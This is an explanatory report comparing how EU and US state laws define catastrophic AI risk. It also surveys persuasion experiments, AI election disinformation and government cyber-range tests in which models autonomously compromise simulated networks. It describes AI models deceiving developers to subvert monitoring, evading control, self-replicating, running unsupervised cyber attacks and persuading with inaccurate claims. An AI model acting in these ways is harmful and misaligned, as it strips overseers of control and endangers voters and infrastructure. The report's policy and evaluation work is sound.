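# Worst-case harms from AI, and whether regulation can address them

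## The harms that laws name and how they define them

Frontier AI models are those at or near the most capable level of their time. The law regulating them is young and deals with the largest harms that might come from them. These models are general-purpose. A single model, trained on a very large body of text, images and code, can translate, write software, answer questions in biology and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Legislators in the European Union and three American states have written rules for such models to address a short list of extreme harms: large cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control and, in Europe, mass manipulation. Some advocates of stricter rules add human extinction to the list.

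Public debate often groups these worries under the phrase "uncontrolled AI", which can mean either AI that is not subject to any rules or AI that its operators cannot direct or stop. People easily confuse the two. A company may obey every law and still lose control of a model, and an unregulated model may work exactly as its user intends, which is dangerous if the user wants a weapon. Passing a law subjects AI to rules, but it gives operators the ability to stop a system only if someone knows how to build that ability in and the law requires them to do so.

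### The basic terms

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act does not specify how to combine them. Multiplying them is the simplest way, but it gives odd results at the extremes. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, yet few governments would treat the two alike.

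The literature often refers to catastrophic, existential and systemic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would therefore be catastrophic but not existential. Systemic risk is the EU's legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition depends less on the number of victims than on where the danger comes from and how it spreads.

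For all three harms, it also matters who, if anyone, intended them. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. These problems need different remedies, since refusing a would-be poisoner's request does not stop a model from acting against its own developer. The two can also occur together, as when a criminal uses an AI agent to attack one company and the agent then attacks others that the criminal never chose.

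### From Bletchley to the International AI Safety Report

The official list of harms goes back to November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that intentional misuse or unintended problems of control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the word "extinction". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also listed disinformation as a danger that frontier models may amplify.

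The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the same summit. Its second full edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. The third group covers effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which the report calls "systemic risks", though the EU uses that phrase quite differently.

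Some of the same people worked on the legal texts, which share some of the same vocabulary. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The drafters took "international approaches" into account when choosing their list of risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, opens with legislative findings that refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, according to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The findings don't mention manipulation, which came up at Bletchley and in both editions of the scientific report.

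### Systemic risk in European law

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build products on top of a model.

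The definition's capability condition changes as the technology advances, because the most advanced models of one year are ordinary the next. A scam that much weaker models already make easy may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it has many victims. The definition refers to the Union market because the Act's legal basis is market regulation, but this wording fits poorly with harms such as a pandemic, which is bad mainly for reasons other than its effect on trade. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money.

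European legislators have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes the amendments as targeted, with later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, and clarifications and simplifications. The wording of Article 3 analysed here predates these amendments.

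More concrete matter stands in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can sign to help demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act. Signing is no conclusive proof of compliance. Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm.** This covers attacks and also accidents. A model contributes to the risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use.
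- **Loss of control.** Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the possible origins are deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI models.
- **Cyber offence.** The concern is large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, which a model might enable by finding vulnerabilities or by writing and running the code that exploits them.
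- **Harmful manipulation.** This is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must always assess these four risks and then look for others. The Code suggests areas to consider, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It also lists features that help to mark a risk as systemic, such as speed that outpaces countermeasures, the power of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm, and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

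### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its authors chose a definition with numbers in it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

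- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An incident must meet every part of this definition. Sixty deaths in a crash caused by a model's faulty advice would meet the size requirement but not the conduct requirement. Murder and theft, which are among the listed crimes, ordinarily require a guilty state of mind, and SB 53 contains no rule for deciding whether a model had one. The definition may therefore cover a model that kills in pursuit of a goal but not one that kills by mistake.

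The definition expressly excludes some risks. It does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal name for a broadly trained general-purpose model. This last exception is a rough way of accounting for uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had. However, the exception covers only information, and patient help with a failing laboratory procedure, fitted to one person's mistakes, has no obvious equivalent in a library.

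New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's two thresholds, three kinds of conduct and exceptions. It also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a stock-market panic after an attack could not by itself push the losses past $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

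The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same effective date. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, and the enacted texts support this description. The three acts impose different duties but use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue to determine which models and companies they cover.

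Under the Californian act, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay as they are unless legislators decide on their own to change them.

### The definitions side by side

Since the three states use the same words, one column serves for all of them.

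| Harm | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Specified risk, if aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not listed |
| Cyber attack | Specified risk, whether the model helps human attackers or acts alone | Listed if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| CBRN weapons | Specified risk, covering attacks and accidents | Listed if the model gives expert-level assistance |
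| Loss of control | Specified risk: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Listed if the model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Extinction | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Minimum size | No figure; significant impact on the Union market | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
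| Status in October 2026 | AI Act in force, as amended in July 2026; the Code is voluntary | California in force; New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 |

EU rules and the American state laws differ most clearly on manipulation. A campaign that turned an election with invented scandals would be a clear example of a systemic risk under the EU rules. The state laws would not cover it, because political persuasion is not among the conduct they list and a stolen election causes no deaths or property damage to count. The closest conduct they list is extortion and "theft by false pretense", so an unsupervised model that tricked people out of more than a billion dollars in one incident could qualify.

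The cyber row hides a gap that seems to me larger than the missing manipulation entry.

On a plain reading, the state definitions cover a cyber attack only if no human meaningfully supervised the model or if the model evaded its controls. They would therefore not cover an attack by a gang that used a frontier model to find weak points in a power grid but directed each step itself, even if the damage reached $5 billion. For weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, the state definitions focus on the help a model gives a human. The European wording treats cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction alike, covering anything that significantly lowers the barriers for attackers.

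European and American definitions of loss of control differ. The European one depends on whether people can still direct, modify or shut down the model, while the American one uses the word "evading", which refers to something the model does. If a bank relied on a model so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off, the European wording might cover the situation. The American wording would not, because the model would not have evaded anyone.

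Experts do not agree on what "loss of control" means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no common one. They found little help in older industries. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. For AI, a central disagreement is whether the loss must be permanent. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a state with no clear way to regain control, but the EU's Code has no such condition. An agent that operated outside human control for a weekend before engineers shut it down could count under the Code but probably not under the report. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has one of the broader definitions,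 which includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Taken alone, those words would cover many ordinary software faults.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, using economic impact as a stand-in for both measures, and they warn that the boundaries are not exact. The scheme is still useful for reading statutes because it shows the range of harms a single legal term can cover.

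None of these four instruments lists extinction as a separate harm. The American definitions would cover it only if it came from a single incident of a listed kind, and would put it in the same class as a disaster with 51 victims, because their threshold is more than 50 deaths. A slow decline in which people handed over one institution after another to machines would be hard to fit under those definitions. The European rules would cover extinction through loss of control or a CBRN attack, with irreversibility as an aggravating feature. Some legislative proposals start from the technology instead of the harm and define superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in most intellectual tasks, but these four instruments do not.

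### A $600 million attack

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions work. An AI agent, running without human supervision, breaks into the networks of several shipping companies and destroys systems and data worth $600 million. Nobody dies or is seriously injured.

In California, the conduct fits the definition because an unsupervised cyberattack is on the statute's list, but the damage is $400 million short of the $1 billion threshold, and there are no casualties that could qualify it instead. The attack is therefore not a catastrophe under the statute. However, the definition concerns risk, which can exist even when the worst outcome doesn't happen. After such an attack, the developer would struggle to argue that a billion-dollar one was unforeseeable.

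Whether the developer would have to report the attack depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control both count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, so neither applies. It is less clear whether the attack counts as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Lawyers for the developer would argue that the risk materialises only when the damage passes $1 billion. A regulator could answer that the phrase includes no dollar figure, and that the $600 million of harm came from a risk that might have produced more. The developer's reading seems more natural. Deception would more clearly require a report, because it counts even if it causes no damage. The model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way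 that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

Small changes to the facts can change whether the attack qualifies. It would qualify if it seriously injured 51 people, whatever the cost of the damage. Two attacks that each caused $600 million in damage would total $1.2 billion, but neither would qualify if they were separate incidents, and SB 53 does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. If a human hacker had supervised the agent throughout, the attack would not qualify even with $2 billion in damage, unless the agent also evaded control.

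The size of the loss matters less under the European texts. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so a provider that follows the Code must have assessed it before any attack. The AI Act's term for harm that has already happened, "serious incident", includes serious harm to property and has no minimum figure, so $600 million would presumably be enough. The victims' location could cause more difficulty. If all the shipping companies were in Asia, the provider might dispute that the attack showed a significant impact on the Union market. A regulator would then have to rely on the model's reach in Europe or on the likelihood that the next attack would hit Europe.

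## Disinformation and manipulation

Manipulation is the only systemic risk on the EU's list that the American state laws leave out. It is also the easiest of those risks to study, because researchers can pay thousands of people to argue with a chatbot about housing policy and measure whether their views change. Researchers cannot run a comparable trial with a blackout or a pathogen.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Before it can change an election, someone must produce it, distribute it and get voters to look at it. Enough voters must then believe it and act on it to alter the result. AI has made production cheaper, and most of the disagreement is about how much this affects the later steps.

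### Producing and spreading the message

The ad maker Fred Davis estimates that a scene for a campaign advertisement that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate (IBTimes UK, *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*, 2026). Generating text costs almost nothing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under those names in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the work (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026).

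Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, two researchers on media and misinformation, think that the difficulty of producing misinformation was never what held it back. Anyone can take a photograph out of context, slow down a video or lie, and these methods already work well enough for people who want to believe the story. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that demand drives misinformation, since its consumers mostly go looking for it because it suits their loyalties and grievances. Better quality doesn't make people trust content either, and a blurry phone video that the BBC has vouched for will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

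AI also does little to lower the cost of reaching an audience. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 US presidential election, and an AI-generated ad needs a paid slot just like a filmed one. Unpaid posts avoid that cost but have to get past the platforms' moderators. AI may help with this, because an operator can use it to keep rewording a post until some versions get through, as the former Facebook engineer Frances Haugen points out in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

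Disinformation that gets through may still not reach new readers. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), though they expect AI to make such operations much more dangerous. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

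### What the persuasion experiments found

AI has a clearer advantage once a voter is paying attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured the persuasive effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

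GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later. Using personal details about the participant added only 0.43 percentage points, although many people fear that such details will let AI find each voter's weak spot. Model size mattered somewhat more, with a fitted trend of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves.

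Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

The claims became less accurate as their number grew. The researchers used an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, and it rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

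When the team told one model to fabricate evidence, the model made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves may not be what persuades people. Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones and starts including false ones.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Three concerned political attitudes. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

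| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were about as likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether a small or large share of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

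The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over a control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The sum was small and the cause was popular, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could get someone to change their vote.

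Most of the effect on attitudes also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up found no lasting effect of either on donations.

### From paid participants to voters

All the participants in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas a real campaign has to win the attention of people who are busy or bored by politics. Voters can leave a conversation after one message, and those most hostile to a candidate will probably never start one. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, since the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have in ordinary life.

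Voters also hear from the other side. In the laboratory, a participant hears one persuader and answers the survey at once, but during an election people see rival advertisements and news reports and talk to relatives before they vote. Field experiments, which include these competing influences, find very small effects. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 such experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and had little effect on them.

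Even so, a small effect can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million in 2000. Suppose one in a hundred Florida voters had talked at length with a persuasive chatbot, and one in a hundred of those had switched candidates as a result. About 600 people would have switched, moving the margin by about 1,200 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This example assumes that only one campaign had the chatbot. Such an effect would also be very hard to prove, because no poll could detect 600 switched votes among six million.

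### AI in elections from 2023 to 2026

Counts of AI fakes were low in the 2024 elections, which many observers had expected such fakes to disrupt. In studies collected by Simon and Altay, researchers in India examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (synthetic recordings of real people) in the British general election, and 11 in the French and EU elections combined. Meta said AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections.

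Slovakia's 2023 election is the best-known case in which a deepfake may have changed the result. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging it. He lost, but distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread, and nobody has shown that the recording caused his defeat. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily.

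Counts of this kind include only what fact-checkers noticed and could recognise as AI, so they are more likely to include crude videos than competent text. They are also unlikely to include private conversations with chatbots, which never go viral. Simon and Altay claim only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, so subtler ones remain possible.

Political ads that used AI were common by the US midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 of them by early September. By 11 October the project had found 220, at a cost of $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported the project's final estimate of at least $187 million. These totals are probably too low,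 because many ads do not disclose their use of AI.

More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists quoted by KPBS concluded that the ads had not swayed voters, partly because so many were absurd, such as one that showed a Michigan Senate candidate hidden in a Trojan horse. This is professional opinion, not measurement. The election results alone are weak evidence of the ads' effect. A losing candidate might have lost by more without them, and in the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's supporters used AI ads in both the primary he won and the general election he lost.

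### Personas, chatbots and the liar's dividend

The sceptical case rests heavily on distribution and trust, and both could change if AI accounts behaved like members of a community rather than advertisements. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a goal, adapt to the replies they receive and need little human supervision. One of these agents might spend months in a gardening group or a veterans' forum before mentioning politics. By then, other members would know it, and it could reach them without paid advertising.

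People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a few thousand apparently independent accounts could create the impression of a majority. Whoever ran the accounts could also use them to harass a journalist or local official until the target gave up, which would do damage without persuading anyone.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and do not show that a swarm has changed an election. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, likewise treats swarms as a plausible next step whose capabilities are still emerging. For now, the personas are better evidence of what an operator could build than of how voters would respond.

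Ordinary chatbots offer another way around the distribution problem, because people choose to use them. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five US voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Political groups on the left and the right have begun to study how models describe candidates and how to influence the answers. Some foreign operators may be trying to influence them through the training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, which suggests to Schroeder and colleagues that it publishes mainly for the software that collects this data.

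Fakes can also help a politician caught on a genuine recording, who can claim that it is AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that it adds much to plain denial, since partisans already excuse their own side. Verification could still become harder. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those the chatbots had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a scandalous recording is genuine may therefore get a useless answer.

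### A worst case, and whether the law would call it catastrophic

The worst plausible outcome is probably worse than one stolen election. Schroeder and colleagues describe a campaign that slowly undermines trust in courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts "emergency" measures, such as postponing a vote or rejecting a certified result. This damage may be harder to reverse than a stolen election, because a country needs those institutions to rerun a vote.

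Manipulation could also happen more quietly, without a swarm, through the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that the companies building the most persuasive systems could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The exposure problem would not apply, because people already use the chatbots, and frequent use might replace the influence that wears off between conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition has this effect. Simon and Altay expect that users, journalists or regulators would catch all but the subtlest attempts. The risk therefore depends largely on whether an attempt subtle enough to escape notice could still influence people.

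Neither scenario would count as catastrophic under the three American state laws. Even a fake recording that set off deadly riots would probably fall outside them, because incitement is not among the types of conduct they list.

In Europe, the difficulty is that a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a model small enough to run on a laptop can persuade this well, safety duties on the largest developers will miss much of the danger.

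### Labels and platform duties in Europe

The AI Act deals with everyday deception mainly through the transparency rules in Article 50. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, but deepfakes in satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Publishers of AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

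These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gives providers until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks to systems that were already on the market. The Act also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot built to deceive, but it would be hard to apply to one that persuades people with a large number of mostly accurate claims.

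Labels help readers who want to know where a video came from, and they make undisclosed fakes easier to punish. But they seem to do little to make the message less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that earlier research found messages no less persuasive when people knew AI had written them. A foreign intelligence service won't label its work, and it can choose a model that doesn't mark its output.

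The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms distribute content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. An early test came in December 2024, when Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok later that month. The public evidence was far more about coordinated accounts and paid influencers than about AI.

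Rules about coordination have an advantage over rules about truth because a platform can look for thousands of accounts acting together without deciding whether their opinions are correct. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such coordination, with public audits, but concede that these swarms of accounts will learn to imitate real grassroots movements. A platform with detection strict enough to catch them would sometimes silence real people, who also post in bursts when something angers them.

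### Deepfake laws and free speech in the United States

No general federal law requires political ads to disclose their use of AI. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, but not all require a label. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) cites polling in which 78% of registered voters favoured a ban on AI content that makes deceptive claims about candidates. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

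In 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with a synthetic version of her voice. California then passed two laws, which Kohls and other publishers and platforms challenged in *Kohls v. Bonta*. AB 2839 let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed with malice, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez ruled against both laws. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The law singled out speech by its content, so the state had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Protecting elections is a compelling interest, but Mendez thought that the law restricted too much protected speech and that California had less restrictive options, including answering false speech with true speech. He ruled against AB 2655 because Section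 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and a state cannot override it.

A statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. In 2012, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Part of the reasoning is that an official with the power to punish political lies could use it against critics, and that parody is often literally false. Mandatory labels raise a separate problem because they force a speaker to say something. In an earlier ruling, Mendez observed that the label California demanded would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

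Rules requiring smaller AI labels on ads are more likely to survive a court challenge, but an advertiser can comply with them and still run fabricated content. In the Michigan race, an ad showed a fabricated scene of the candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". According to IBTimes UK, the ad carried an AI disclaimer.

Narrower laws are easier to defend. States can generally punish deliberate lies about when, where or how to vote, and officials can check such claims without judging anyone's politics. Rules on how messages are delivered can also help. In 2024, as many as 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million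 for falsifying the caller ID.

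## Cyber attacks

Researchers can measure how well an AI model breaks into computers by building a network for it to attack, but they can't test whether a break-in would lead to a disaster such as a blackout. The evidence is therefore good on the early steps of a cyber attack but limited on how an intrusion becomes a disaster.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first finds a weakness, such as a programming error or a reused password. They use it to get into one machine and then spread through the network, gaining the rights of more powerful users until they control the important systems. They do the damage last, by stealing files, locking them for ransom, wiping them or interfering with machinery the computers run.

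A cyber attack succeeds only if every stage works. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of each stage succeeding, given that the earlier stages did. Over a long attack, small differences in reliability compound. An attacker who gets each of 32 steps right 96% of the time, and cannot retry, will complete about 27% of attacks. At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. Real attackers can usually retry, so this is only a rough picture, but it helps explain how a fairly modest improvement can make an ineffective model dangerous.

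AI is now used in the first three stages of an attack. Models find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, criminals use AI agents to probe and break into systems on the internet, and models have taken over entire simulated networks. Public reports of the fourth stage mostly describe stolen data and interrupted services.

### How quickly the test results changed

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that AI could help with many parts of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one by itself. It described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed. It added that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

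The capability finding was out of date within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them practise attacks on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

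In April the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, which is hardly reliable, so that result alone did not refute the February report. In May a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. After a year, 16 minutes would become about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*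 leaves open whether this is the start of a faster trend. The test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not find the length at which the model would start to fail.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run. The table below gives the counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

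| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
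| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

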